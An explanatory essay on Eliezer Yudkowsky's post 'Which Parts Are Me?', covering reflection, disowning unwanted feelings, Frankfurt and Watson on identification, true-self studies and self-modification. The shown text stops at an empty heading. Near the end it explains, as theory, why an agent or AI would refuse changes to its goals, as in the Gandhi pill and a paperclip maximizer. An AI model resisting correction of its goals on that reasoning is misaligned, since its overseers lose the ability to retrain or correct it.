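# Yudkowsky's "Which Parts Are 'Me'?": Choosing Which Parts of One's Mind to Endorse

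## What the post says and where it came from

"Which Parts Are 'Me'?" is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American artificial intelligence researcher and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He published it on 22 October 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and later moved it to the discussion site LessWrong. The essay is about how people should regard their own feelings and urges that they disapprove of. Yudkowsky holds that a person is wholly their brain but need not accept everything it does as "me".

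He was writing almost a post a day at the time. Readers call the whole body of work the Sequences, and MIRI's *Rationality* (2015) gathered around 340 of the posts into one ebook. Volunteers on LessWrong also reread them in order, one a day. Their page for this one, *[SEQ RERUN] Which Parts Are “Me”?*, has a summary of three short sentences, the last of them about drawing "mental separation lines" that can make a person more reflective. The post's neighbours were these:

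- Summer 2008: a long run of posts on metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true.
- 14 October: "Why Does Power Corrupt?", which tells a story that the later post relies on.
- 21 October: "Ethics Notes", replies to readers' comments on the posts of the preceding week.
- 22 October: "Which Parts Are 'Me'?"
- 23 October: "Inner Goodness", which Yudkowsky labelled a follow-up.
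- December 2008 and January 2009: most of Fun Theory, a series on what would make a very long and technologically free life worth living.

Yudkowsky filed the post under "morality", because he thinks people choose where the self ends and do not discover it.

### Some terms

Suppose someone insults a woman and she wants revenge. If she also wishes she did not want it, that wish is a second-order desire, a desire about her desires. Reflection is reasoning about one's own thoughts and feelings using the same methods as for anything else. She reflects when she asks what triggered her anger, whether she remembers the insult correctly, and what revenge would achieve. If she approves of the desire after examining it, she has given it her reflective endorsement.

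Identification means accepting a desire, a feeling or a habit of thought as part of oneself, and disowning is the opposite. It is a further step after approval or disapproval, since the woman could think her vengefulness ugly and still count it as hers. Self-modification means deliberately changing one's own mind or the machinery that runs it, as she would if she took a drug that removed her vengefulness. Counting to ten and letting the insult pass is not self-modification, because she has only resisted the urge, which is as strong as ever.

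Yudkowsky distinguishes reflection in this sense from introspection. One reader commented that they constantly analysed themselves but were still extremely emotional, and wondered whether they were introspective without being reflective. Yudkowsky replied that the two were "not at all the same". A person can dwell on a feeling for hours without considering that it might have a cause or be mistaken.

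A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Which Parts Are “Me”?* gives a small real-life example. The commenter remembers asking for a doll's accessory in second or third grade, then telling the parents to hold off when it was offered. The child still wanted it but proposed waiting a month to see whether the want lasted, on the theory that a real one would. The child put off deciding whether to endorse the desire until there was better evidence.

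### Three thoughts about the same loss

Yudkowsky uses three thoughts about the end of a relationship to show how a person comes to draw a border inside their own mind. The first is "Never seeing ex-girlfriend-X again is so terribly unbearably sad!" The second is "Why am I so terribly sad?" In the third, the thinker curses "my stupid brain" for obsessing about her when he just wants to get over it.

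In the first thought, sadness is a property of the situation. Yudkowsky points out that the sentence contains no "I". The thinker can therefore question only the situation. He could ask whether she has really gone for good, but not whether he is sadder than the loss warrants, because the thought includes nobody who feels sad. Yudkowsky calls this the intensity of simple passion, and he advises people who prize it above everything else to stop there.

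The second thought is a question, and it attributes the sadness to an "I". A person's sadness has causes, an intensity and a duration, and the thinker can ask about any of them. He might find that he is sad because he slept badly, or that he misses having company more than he misses her. He might also find that his sadness fits the loss.

In the third thought, the man separates his brain, which does the obsessing, from "I", who suffers from it and wants it to stop. He no longer asks why he is sad, and has decided that this particular sadness is something happening to him.

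That can sound like a belief in a soul that lives apart from the body, but Yudkowsky denies it. Everything he is must be in his brain somewhere, he writes, "because there is nowhere else for it to be". But the word "me" already includes his brain and excludes his computer's processor, and he sees no contradiction in also excluding the events in his brain that he does not control, does not want and does not agree with. The last condition seems to matter most. Elsewhere in the post he counts the sadness of death among the emotions that "must be me if anything is me" because he judges it right, even though nobody summons that sadness at will or enjoys having it.

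Near the end, Yudkowsky returns to this progression as instructions for bringing someone else to reflection, and he adds a stage missing from the three sample thoughts. The learner first moves from "this is terribly sad" to "I feel X". The learner then judges the feeling and wishes not to have it. Yudkowsky offers two grounds for this judgment, that a human being should not be like this or that the emotion does not fit the event. The learner only then thinks "I wish my brain wouldn't do this", as if the feeling came from outside.

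The added stage matters because the man may stop there. If he asks why he is so sad and concludes that he ought to be, he has reflected on the feeling and endorsed it, and he has no reason to go on to the third thought. He disowns the feeling only after judging that he shouldn't have it, and that judgment needs some standard of what people should feel. Without this stage, the three thoughts could be mistaken for a simple technique for detaching from any painful feeling.

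Yudkowsky calls the last step a Rubicon, after the river Julius Caesar crossed with his army in 49 BC, after which he could not turn back. Yudkowsky had not heard of anyone successfully returning to the unreflective state, though he thought some had tried.

Getting to the third thought does not make the feeling go away. A reader asked whether one could treat depression by dismissing it as a defective part of the brain talking. Yudkowsky answered that wishing the brain would stop "doesn't command your brain". In his view, dismissing the feeling can still keep a person from being swept along by it, concluding that life itself is awful, and then thinking up more reasons to be depressed.

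### The pleasure of unchecked power

The post's other main example comes from Yudkowsky's own life. He describes it in a few lines, having told the story at length eight days earlier in "Why Does Power Corrupt?" The first time a journalist wrote about him, the result was a hatchet job, which took him entirely by surprise. He knew that reporters sometimes wrote such pieces but had assumed they did so only out of malice. It had not occurred to him that someone might write one because the hostile profile is a cliché and an easy way to fill a few column inches.

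He responded by writing an autobiographical story about how it felt to be on the receiving end. As he wrote, he noticed that journalism was a case of unchecked power, because a reporter can present one side however they like and the subject can do nothing about it. He also noticed that his own piece might appear as journalism, where he thought the standards were far lower than in science. He could tell only his side and make the reporter look bad, and nobody would challenge him.

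He stresses that he did not intend to do it and was not even wondering whether to. The thought alone set off a huge surge of pleasure, which he compares to the high of making a discovery or helping someone. He recognised it at once, sat motionless and fought it down. It did not go away just because he wanted it to, but it was gone after a few minutes. He never sent the story anywhere.

Yudkowsky could recognise the surge because he had been familiar with an explanation for it since about 1995. People who use power to take more mates and more food for their children leave more descendants. But nobody wins followers by announcing that plan, and people are poor liars. So natural selection could favour people who sincerely believe that the present rulers are corrupt and must go, and who start to enjoy power only once they have it. In Yudkowsky's telling, the young revolutionary is honest and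 has no plan to abuse his position, not even an unconscious one, but his brain already contains circuitry, unknown to him, that will make him enjoy power. The summary in *ethical injunction*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, similarly states that the cleanest way not to signal corruption is to believe honestly that one will not become corrupt.

He offers this explanation tentatively, acknowledging that readers may call it a just-so story. He also raises what he considers the most important objection, which is that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be egalitarian and to stop any one man from rising far above the rest, so chiefs like the one in his story may not have existed for evolution to act on. A commenter argued that what Yudkowsky felt at his keyboard doesn't require a special drive for power, since it could have come from the general taste animals and people have for testing boundaries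 and finding out what they can get away with. Another, half joking, congratulated him on having resisted revenge as well as power. This points to a real difficulty, because a man who has just been wronged and sees a way to hurt the person responsible may feel a rush from the prospect of revenge, from power, or from both, and a single episode can't show which.

The argument about the self depends little on which explanation is right. It requires only that Yudkowsky had a strong feeling he did not choose, had a name for it, and did not let it determine what he did. The name need not come from evolutionary theory. He notes that George Washington refused a crown without knowing that theory, and perhaps it was enough for Washington to know some history and think of the temptation as a sin.

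In the later post, Yudkowsky says he thought at the time that his brain was dumping a large dose of unwanted reward on him, and that "I am being tempted" would not quite have described his state. The deliberate process he usually thinks of as himself, the little voice in his head, was not close to being swayed. He had already decided and only had to enforce the decision. He contrasts this with a mind that thinks "How tempting!", with no "I" in the thought to be tempted. From there it is a short step to "How wonderful it is to exercise power!" The grieving man was in the same position in his first thought. In both cases the attraction seems to be part of the world, where nobody can question it.

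Yudkowsky's denial that he was tempted depends on where he draws the boundary of "I". In a post eight days earlier, he had written freely about the temptation of power and fighting it off, and nothing about the incident had changed since. If "I" covers his whole brain, he was tempted and resisted, but if it covers only the deliberating part, the temptation arose outside him. Both descriptions fit every fact he reports, so the episode illustrates disowning an impulse but gives no independent reason to believe the surge was not his. He also resisted the impulse without modifying himself, since the circuit was presumably just as ready to fire the next day.

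"Why Does Power Corrupt?" opened a series on ethical injunctions, which the entry *ethical injunction* defines as rules against doing something "even when it's the right thing to do". The entry's example is robbing a bank to give the money to a good cause. Such rules exist to protect people from their own cleverness and from what the entry calls corrupted hardware, a brain that can sincerely compute the wrong answer. Someone who believes that about their brain can use the thought "my brain is doing this" to consider one of its verdicts without yet accepting it while they decide what to do.

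Yudkowsky wrote that someone who, like him, has beaten the temptation once should look for ways to avoid holding unchecked power, and should not conclude that they can now be trusted with it. A commenter added that people who know a temptation is common like to collect stories of the times they resisted it, and that a new tribal leader may have resisted dozens of times, both before and while abusing power. Yudkowsky agreed that a handful of such anecdotes, without a record vouched for by neutral parties, should earn someone praise for each occasion but no further trust.

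### What reflection is supposed to bring

Yudkowsky claims several benefits for people who cross his Rubicon. He says they are more stable, in that a momentary passion is less likely to change their minds. He recalls being unsettled by the first unreflective person he met, who changed so fast that they seemed to have no anchors. He also says that reflection gives a personality visibly more depth and complexity, and that it makes people more moral by letting them make choices about things they would otherwise take for granted or leave to their brains. He compares this to a prisoner who becomes aware of the prison and so gets a chance to escape it sometimes.

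One reader's experience lends the last claim some support. The reader quit smoking by calling the craving "the beast", so that "I want a smoke" became "the beast is hungry", and had stayed off cigarettes for nearly ten years. But this was the fifth or sixth attempt, and the reader said the trick had not worked all by itself. Practice at quitting may have helped as much.

Otherwise the benefits rest on what Yudkowsky has seen, as he half concedes by adding "at least in my experience and observation" to the claim about morality. He can't compare himself before and after the shift, since he says he has been reflective for as long as he can remember. The commenter who put off the doll's accessory also had no memory of a time before it, and asked whether anyone had a story about triggering it. Yudkowsky's evidence therefore comes from people he watched change, including at least one whom he helped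 make the shift and who then seemed to him more like "a real person". In that case he was judging the result of his own teaching, and he already admired the quality he was looking for.

The moral claim also needs narrower wording than "makes you more moral". Yudkowsky's reason is that reflection creates opportunities for moral choice, but a person can choose badly. Someone who learns to treat a feeling as an imposition by the brain could treat a pang of guilt that way as easily as a rush of power.

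## Who decides what counts as part of the self

A person who can disown guilt as easily as a rush of power needs some way to tell a good border from a bad one. Yudkowsky doesn't think neuroscience could supply it. Nobody can test a piece of neural tissue to find out whether it is part of "me", he writes, because the matter is "not predicted so much as chosen". Written out as premises and a conclusion, his argument is roughly this:

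1. Everything a person is must be somewhere in their brain.
2. A person can still leave some of what happens in the brain out of "me" without contradiction.
3. No test on brain tissue shows which side of the border a part falls on.
4. A person must therefore accept or reject each part.
5. They should do so according to what they think human beings in general, and they themselves, ought to be.
6. What human beings ought to be is a moral question.

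Conclusion: which parts of the brain are "me" is a moral question, and people answer it by choosing.

The step from premise 3 to premise 4 is the weakest. Who owns a banknote is a fact that people can find out or get wrong, but they find it out from the note's history, not from a chemical test. What counts as part of the self might similarly depend on something other than tissue, such as how long a desire has lasted or how closely it fits with the person's other concerns. Yudkowsky would have to rule out such facts before concluding that only a choice remains, and he doesn't try to.

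"Chosen" also suggests more freedom than Yudkowsky thinks he has. He plainly doesn't think he could just as well have disowned the sadness of death. Someone who follows premise 5 is applying a standard, and can apply it badly.

Applying the standard to a single feeling can also lead to two answers. A man may think that people ought not to be vengeful, and also that decent people admit to their vengefulness when they feel it. He then condemns the feeling and still counts it as his. One commenter on the post took roughly this position, counting unwanted thoughts as part of the self while taking care not to act on them. The commenter put it as "right now I am a person who is experiencing X", and wished to become someone who rarely experienced it. The commenter and Yudkowsky could agree about which feelings are bad and what to do about them, and still disagree about which ones belong to the self.

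### The problem of the chooser

If the self is whatever a person accepts, something has to do the accepting. If that something is already part of the self, at least one part is there without having been chosen. Otherwise, something outside the self decides what the self contains.

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed a closely related problem in a 1971 essay on free will. He imagined a drug addict who hates his addiction. The man wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this last want a second-order volition. It is stronger than a mere second-order desire because the man wants to act on the desire, not just to have it. By forming this volition, the addict makes one desire "more truly his own" and withdraws from the other. He can then meaningfully say that a force other than his own moves him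 to take the drug. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", an addict who may have the same conflicting desires, and may plan cleverly to satisfy them, but doesn't care which one prevails.

Yudkowsky's man who curses his brain for obsessing over an ex-girlfriend is in much the same position as Frankfurt's unwilling addict. But he could also ask whether he wants to have this attitude towards his grief, then whether he wants to want that, and so on. Frankfurt anticipated this regress and answered that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders of desire and leaves no further question to ask.

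Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a desire about desires is still only a desire. Adding one to an inner conflict introduces another competing desire without giving any of them authority over the rest. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes Watson's judgment of the decisive commitment, "This is arbitrary", and Frankfurt's later admission that the idea had been "terribly obscure".

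Frankfurt tried again in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), where he compared a person evaluating their desires to someone checking a sum. A careful person could go on checking forever, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once they are confident that further checking would give the same result. Likewise, a person is wholehearted about a desire when they endorse it without reservation and expect that no further inquiry would change their mind.

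This gives the regress a reasonable place to end. Peeters accepts this but argues that Frankfurt's later accounts still don't give sufficient grounds for personhood. The more serious problem for Yudkowsky's purposes is that people can be wholehearted about almost anything. Checking a sum is meant to establish whether the answer is correct, but confidence that one will go on wanting something doesn't show that it is worth wanting. Frankfurt says in a footnote to the 1971 essay that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, with no moral stance behind them.

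Watson looked to a person's values for the authority to decide what counts as part of the self. To value something is to think it good, and people can desire things they don't value at all. His examples are a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath and a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no good at all in injuring his opponent, not even a small benefit that other considerations outweigh. If such a desire gives him a reason to do anything, Watson argues, it is a reason to get rid of the desire, for example by taking a cold shower.

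Yudkowsky's wish that his brain would stop is a wish about a desire, the form Frankfurt described. But he bases the wish on judgments of worth, which puts him closer to Watson. His surge of pleasure at the thought of hurting the reporter is much like the urge of Watson's squash player. He doesn't describe weighing the pleasure against other considerations.

On this reading, a person accepts or rejects parts of their mind according to their values. But values have origins too, often in parents and neighbours, and one can ask why they should determine what belongs to the self. Watson himself gives an example that is awkward for this view, a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. Unlike a celibate who sees something good in sex but gives it up for something better, this man thinks he loses nothing by giving it up. His judgment is sincere and comes from his values,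 yet it excludes a large and lasting part of his life from his self.

The simplest way to avoid the circularity is to use "self" in two senses. The whole person, good and bad parts together, chooses which parts to approve of, and those parts make up the narrower "me". The whole person exists before any choice, so nothing has to create itself. A commenter on the post suggested a different solution, from the psychologist William James, that doesn't require a permanent owner of the thoughts. In James's account, each passing thought adopts some earlier thoughts as its own and disowns others, and the next thought adopts or disowns it in turn.

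Under either repair, Yudkowsky's description of "I" as the victim of the brain, struggling against it, can only be a figure of speech for one part of a person struggling with another. The repairs also explain how there can be a chooser, but not whether it chooses well. Yudkowsky had touched on that question in "Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom" (July 2008), arguing that people have no choice but to examine their minds with the minds they have. The examination can still correct mistakes, provided the standards it uses are themselves open to revision.

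### Coalitions and inner voices

Robin Hanson doubted that a person has any single chooser. He commented that each person contains whole societies of mind, which form and re-form coalitions as circumstances change. When a coalition declares itself the "real me", as he said sometimes happens, Hanson advised being as sceptical as one would be of a part of the United States that called itself the "real America".

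Yudkowsky replied that "a fairly stable coalition has gained control of my fingers", and that anyone interested in his blog posts or his source code could presumably deal with that. Hanson answered that the coalition was probably less coherent and less stable than it looked. He wrote that ruling coalitions like to appear united and largely unopposed, but usually are not. Another commenter predicted that the coalition called Robin Hanson would one day exclude the member who remembers the password, and that nobody would find out.

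Others were discussing views like Hanson's at the time. In *First Person Plural*, a magazine article dated the following month, the psychologist Paul Bloom (2008) described research suggesting that each person contains several selves with different desires, all fighting for control. He also asked whether people are always better off when a "Good Self" wins.

Yudkowsky's reply is good practical advice for someone who wants to correspond with him, but it fails as a defence of his border because it replaces approval with control. When the unwilling addict takes the drug, the craving he disowns controls his fingers. Hanson's rejoinder is also limited. It gives a reason to distrust a coalition's account of itself, but the coalition can still be stable, and its record over months or years is better evidence than that account. The child who waited a month to see whether a want would last was collecting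 this kind of evidence and letting a month of different moods influence the decision.

Jef Allbright, another commenter, complained that Yudkowsky described a "real self" dominating the lesser aspects of the self "as if quite independent systems". He said this during a quarrel, after Yudkowsky had called his abstract language fake. The complaint is only partly fair, since Yudkowsky places the whole self in the brain. But Yudkowsky also writes of "the little voice in your own head" getting a chance to fight back against circuits it doesn't want to be influenced by, which does sound like one system resisting another. He doesn't explain how the voice gets its preferences, or how much those same circuits shaped them.

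One commenter drew the line the other way round, identifying with the bundle of desires, urges and subconscious thinking that feels things, and regarding the inner voice as only a voice that analysed but had little power to affect anything. This frustrated the commenter's parents, who kept insisting that people have to learn to do things they don't want to do. The comment supports Yudkowsky's claim that the brain doesn't come with a marked boundary around the self. It also suggests that people don't choose a boundary purely by their ideals. This commenter seems to have identified with the feelings because they always determined what the commenter did.

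### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim is stealing from the woman who owns him, and he sets out to turn Jim in. Two armed men looking for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck can't bring himself to give Jim up, and tells them the man is white. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong and blames his weakness.

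Huck could follow Yudkowsky's instructions exactly and exclude his sympathy for Jim from his self while keeping the principles of a slave society. He notices that he feels sorry for Jim, judges by everything he has been taught that a person should not feel this way about a runaway slave, and wishes his brain would stop. Frankfurt's test would give the same result if Huck wants his conscience to win, and so would Watson's, since Huck sincerely values returning Jim.

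The philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses the case to argue that people can be better than their principles. On her reading, Huck has come to see Jim as a person much like himself during their time together, and his sympathy is a response to that fact, even though he couldn't state it as a reason. He therefore deserves credit for the lie. In a 1999 paper, she and Timothy Schroeder proposed that praise and blame should depend on how well a motive is integrated with a person's beliefs and desires as a whole, whether or not the person endorses it. Huck could be wrong about how well his sympathy is integrated, and other people might discover it, so this view competes with the idea that he decides what is part of himself by choosing.

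Yudkowsky treats what counts as part of the self as a moral question, so he can answer that Huck got it wrong because Huck's morality was wrong. But this answer makes disowning a feeling riskier than the grieving man's example suggests. A person who is about to disown a feeling needs to consider whether the feeling is right and the standard they are judging it by is wrong. Huck would have done better to keep asking why he felt so strongly about Jim.

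The case also bears on whether disowning an impulse excuses acting on it. If Huck deserves credit for acting on a sympathy he rejects, then a man who acts on a cruelty he rejects can't escape blame just by rejecting it. Frankfurt doesn't excuse the unwilling addict that easily either. Both of the addict's desires are his "in a literal sense", and when he takes the drug he does something he himself wants to do. As Greenspan explains, Frankfurt also rejects the principle that people are morally responsible only for what they could have avoided doing.

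People do excuse one another this way, but only for bad acts. *The True Self*, by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, describes a 2003 study by Pizarro, Uhlmann and Salovey, which found that people blame someone less for a bad act done under overwhelming emotion but don't praise someone less for a good act done in the same state. If people consistently treated overwhelming emotion as not really part of the person, they would reduce both blame and praise.

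Yudkowsky never sent the story, so he doesn't ask to be excused for anything. If he had sent it, "my brain did that" would have been a poor defence, because he had already decided not to and would have been to blame for failing to enforce that decision. Disowning the surge might reasonably reduce his blame for feeling it, since he didn't choose to feel it.

### Where people put the "true self"

Psychologists have tested how people decide what belongs to someone else's self. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) described people who had changed and asked 130 participants whether each change came from the person's "true self", defined as the deepest and most essential aspect of their being, or from a "surface self" learned from society or others. Some changes were for the better, such as a deadbeat father reforming. Others were for the worse, and some were morally neutral, such as switching between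 a Mac and a PC. Participants were more likely to attribute the good changes to the true self.

In a second experiment, with 201 participants, some changes were towards conservative values (from atheist to religious, for example) and others towards liberal ones (from sexist to egalitarian). Participants tended to think the true self was emerging when the change matched their own politics. In a third experiment, this pattern held whether the behaviour came from beliefs or feelings. Strohminger and colleagues give the example of a conservative Christian torn between homosexual desires and the belief that homosexuality is a sin. Liberals tend to count the desires as part of the true self, while conservatives do not.

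These were modest samples, and the political effect was small. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two experiments with 803 Americans recruited online, after registering their plan in advance. On average participants attributed 2.72 of four good changes to the true self, against 2.14 of four bad ones and 1.46 of four neutral ones. The political effect came out much larger than in the original. The average ratings, on a nine-point scale where higher numbers mean that the change reflected the true self more, were these:

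| Participants | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The conservatives' fairly high rating for liberal changes may owe something to the examples, one of which was a greedy person becoming generous.

The replication also shows that people still attribute bad behaviour partly to the true self. When Lee and Feldman asked about the two selves on separate scales from 0 to 100, participants rated bad changes at 55 for the true self and 48 for the surface self. Good changes scored higher than bad ones for the true self, at 68, but about the same for the surface self. On the forced choice, one case reversed the usual pattern. When a boss changed for the better, 180 of 408 participants attributed the change to the true self, compared with 233 of 395 when the boss changed for the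 worse. A reviewer quoted by Chambers (2025), in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, was surprised that the size of the effect depended on which fixed set of stories people read, and thought full randomisation would have been better.

There is some dispute about how generally people see the true self as good. Strohminger and colleagues report the tendency in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and even among misanthropes, though *Nina Strohminger's response* acknowledges that several critics questioned how far it holds across cultures. Strohminger and colleagues also say it can't be mere self-flattery, because people see others' true selves as good just as they do their own. But when Lee and Feldman asked participants directly, the participants rated their own true selves 83 out of 100 for moral goodness and the average person's 72.

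These findings support Yudkowsky's claim that the question is a moral one. People answer it using their own values, even when experimenters ask only what caused a change. They do this for both beliefs and feelings, which counts against any fixed rule that identifies the real person with either reason or passion. The evidence fits less well with the idea that people choose what belongs to the self, because Strohminger and colleagues report that people tend to see positive changes as discoveries of what was always there.

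The experiments don't show that the values are right. A liberal and a conservative can look at the same torn Christian and each conclude that his true self agrees with them. Yudkowsky counts the joy of helping someone as part of himself but not the pleasure of power, as these results would lead us to expect from a person with his values. His strong sense that the surge was not him is therefore good evidence of what he values but weak evidence of what is part of him.

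## What reflection costs, and whether to change one's own mind

Reflection can weaken the feelings a person accepts as well as the ones they disown, even if they have chosen well between them. Yudkowsky says this has happened to him, and he doesn't like it. He didn't mind when the rush he felt at the thought of power faded as he watched it. But he doesn't want to lose any of the joy of helping someone or the sadness of death, and he suspects that reflection has put "a little distance" between him and both. He wishes his brain would stop doing that. One commenter praised the wish as "a finely crafted recursion", since Yudkowsky was applying the technique to its own side effect.

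Yudkowsky had seen the same thing in the person he led through the steps. Their personality became more complex and layered, he says, but they became more distant from their emotions. Reflection had smoothed out both the highs and the lows in their life. He calls this a sad trade-off and wishes it didn't exist.

Observing a feeling seems to create the distance, whatever the observer then decides about the feeling. While the grieving man thinks only about his ex-girlfriend, she has his whole attention. Once he thinks "I am sad", some of his attention shifts to himself, even if he concludes that he ought to be sad. Trying to reduce the distance can increase it. Yudkowsky warns that the effort may draw attention to "the layered depths of your selfhood" and away from the event. Similarly, someone who keeps checking whether they are enjoying a concert hears less of the music. He says he does better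 now that he has straightened out his metaethics and has no specific grounds for doubting his feelings. Doubt may therefore have caused part of the distance, but not all of it.

Yudkowsky minds the loss because he wants to feel the emotion that fits the event. If death is horrible, he writes, he should "fight death, not fight my own grief". A commenter asked how anyone could tell whether death is horrible. Another imagined a world where nobody dies but everyone feels grief at random moments, as much on average as people feel now, and wasn't sure whether it would be better than a world with deaths and no grief. Yudkowsky's position requires death to be bad for some reason besides the pain of the bereaved, because otherwise dulling the grief would be a way of fighting death.

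Yudkowsky would choose stability and deliberation over passion if he had to, for the sake of what he protects. He says his personality already reflects that preference, and he draws a general warning from it: "What you are willing to trade off, will sometimes get traded away." Someone who has already decided that calm matters more than joy has less reason to look for a way to keep both.

### Whether the highs shrink along with the lows

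Yudkowsky's evidence is his impression of himself and of at least one other person. The reader who constantly self-analysed but was still extremely emotional seemed to be a counterexample. Yudkowsky replied that the question is whether more reflection makes a given person less passionate, not how passionate they are overall. The reader then suggested that successful reflection reduces passion and failed reflection increases it, but suspected that this was a fake explanation. The suspicion was reasonable, since anyone could call a person's reflection successful or failed after seeing how they felt.

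Psychologists have tested more limited versions of the claim. In a 2012 paper, Philippe Verduyn and colleagues used daily diaries to compare people who looked back on an event as an outside observer with people who relived it through their own eyes. In both studies, negative emotions were shorter when people took the observer's view. The second study also covered positive events and found the same for positive emotions. Diaries can't establish which came first, though, and it may be easier to step back from a feeling that is already fading.

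Matthew Lieberman and colleagues came closer to testing the step from "this is terribly sad" to "I feel X" in four experiments published in 2011. Participants looked at emotional pictures, and in some conditions they also chose a word for the emotion. In the three experiments with unpleasant pictures, people reported less distress when they labelled the emotion than when they only watched. In the fourth, with pleasant pictures, labelling reduced their pleasure. People expected labelling to increase their distress, even after it had reduced it, so they are not good judges of how observing a feeling changes it.

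Moran and Eyal's 2022 meta-analysis found that taking a distant perspective on an experience weakened emotion by about half a standard deviation on average. The effect was smaller for self-conscious emotions, such as guilt, than for basic ones, such as fear.

This is fairly good support for Yudkowsky's suspicion that the highs shrink too, at least over minutes or days. But the participants received only brief instructions, and none had spent years making reflection a habit, so the experiments can't show that a reflective person's life is flatter as a whole.

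Yudkowsky hopes to find techniques that are "Zenlike but not Zen" and leave a person with full passion in the feelings they accept and distance from the ones they reject. One reader called this a weak version of Stoicism and recommended the ancient philosopher Epictetus, adding that a Stoic would seek distance from highs and lows alike. In Lieberman's experiments, labelling weakened both pleasure and distress, which looks more like the Stoic's result than the one Yudkowsky hopes for.

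### Disabling too much

Some readers had gone much further than observing their feelings. A commenter called Cassandra had discovered reflection when "barely able to even think", and one of her first memories was of relentlessly purging her childhood personality. She then panicked and rebuilt a self from whatever she could find. The more she examined and altered herself, the more distant she became from her emotions, with some very painful side effects. She thought the episode had scarred her mind.

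Yudkowsky answered that he had gone through something similar, more slowly, between about 15 and 19. He described the shared experience as "You find out how to disable pieces of yourself," and said that one day you find you have disabled too much. Unlike Cassandra, he remembered his recovery as a chain of "Undos" that restored his original state. He wondered what rebuilding from available parts would have been like, but didn't intend to repeat the experience to find out.

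Another reader had tried to fit into the roles of a "responsible person" and had turned off abilities vital for learning. The reader realised this but did nothing about it until a spectacular failure. Someone else reported rebuilding themselves at 16 without panic or painful side effects, adding that this "may be scar tissue".

One commenter complained that people were describing a very common experience in bizarre language to make themselves feel special. Another thought that only the deliberateness was unusual, and that people often disown a useful part of themselves without noticing and later have to take it back. The accounts are memories of childhood and adolescence from people who chose to answer a blog post, so they can't show how often disowning a part of oneself goes wrong. But they do show that someone can do it, suffer as a result, and not see the connection for years.

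One reader objected to the method, arguing that detaching from a negative emotion is very different from not having it in the first place. The reader compared the first to Spock, the *Star Trek* character who suppresses his feelings, and the second to the Dalai Lama. In the reader's view, merely disowning an emotion is a step backwards, and it is better to change what the brain predicts will follow from an event, so that it no longer produces the emotion. If the grieving man expects to be alone for the rest of his life, for example, correcting that belief might help more than cursing his brain. The reader also claimed that with the right techniques people can attach almost any emotion they like to an event, but offered only personal experience as evidence.

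The distinction between disowning a feeling and removing it is useful, but it doesn't make removal safer. A man who disowns his sympathy still feels it and may be persuaded by it later, but if he stops feeling it, he loses the evidence that he might have been wrong.

### The loaded gun and Gandhi's pill

At the end of the post, Yudkowsky considers what to do if no technique gives him passion and distance in the right places. "Screw it," he writes, "let's hack the brain so that it works that way." But he adds that he has no confidence in his own judgment of how human nature should change. He would rather leave that to a more powerful mind in the same "metamoral reference frame", meaning roughly one that starts from the same basis for moral judgment.

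Yudkowsky was blunter in the comments, where he wrote that letting people modify their own brain circuitry is "like giving a loaded gun to a 2 ..." unless they have shown that they can build a Friendly AI, his term for an advanced AI that would reliably act for people's good. In his view, even someone who could build one would not know enough to edit themselves, but would understand why they shouldn't.

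The two statements are compatible, since he can want a change and still think nobody is fit to make it. But he did not object to every change people make to their brains. When a reader asked about antidepressants, Yudkowsky called taking one "an act of rebellion" by one part of the brain against another. The same reader later remarked that people take Prozac without hesitation, so perhaps they aren't afraid of self-modification after all. Yudkowsky doesn't say where he would draw the line. A reasonable line would separate treatments that many people have tried and a patient can stop from untested rewiring that might change whether the patient wants to stop.

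To show why a mind would be careful with such changes, Yudkowsky has long used the example of a pill that makes people want to commit murder. In the version in the reference entry *preference stability*, Gandhi refuses the pill because he doesn't want anyone murdered and expects that after taking it he would want to kill people and would do so.

The reasoning has a simple mathematical form. Let *U* be a function that scores outcomes by the agent's present goals, and let *m* be a proposed change to the agent's mind. The agent accepts *m* only if

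E[*U* | *m*] > E[*U* | no change],

where E is the expected value. The same *U* appears on both sides. Gandhi might be delighted with murder after taking the pill, but that future delight earns no points under his present goals. A machine that cares only about making paperclips would refuse to stop caring about them for the same reason. It needs no fondness for its own personality, because it can predict that its successor would make fewer paperclips.

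The rule allows some changes of goals. The LessWrong contributor erratio asked what should happen if only Gandhi could kill a researcher about to complete an unfriendly AI. If Gandhi's *U* counts murders anywhere in the world, he may have to take the pill to prevent a greater number of deaths. If he cares above all about not killing anyone himself, he should refuse it, though he could call himself opposed to murder in either case.

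Some changes are also trivial. *Self-modification, morality, and drugs* considers a person with a pollen allergy, who has to care about pollen to think without being interrupted by sneezing. A drug that removed this concern would hardly be comparable to a murder pill. The post raises the question of whether willingness to edit away a concern is a good guide to whether the concern matters morally. Willingness can't be an infallible guide, since Huck Finn might have been willing to edit away his sympathy for Jim.

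The rule also assumes that the agent knows what a change will do. *Preference stability* notes that less advanced agents may not, so an agent may want to improve itself without changing its preferences but have no way to do it. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes two AIs that differ in this respect. A poorly designed one improves itself haphazardly, and its values drift until it is smart enough to guarantee its own changes, when they freeze wherever they are. A well-designed one can go through a billion successive changes with a guarantee that its values, meaning the criterion it uses to search for actions, stay the same.

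Nobody has written down such a criterion for a human being, let alone a guarantee. People have conflicting wants, weigh them differently on different days, and disagree with themselves about which ones should count. Someone editing their own mind starts out more like the haphazard machine, and can't be sure what *U* to use.

### Three possible edits

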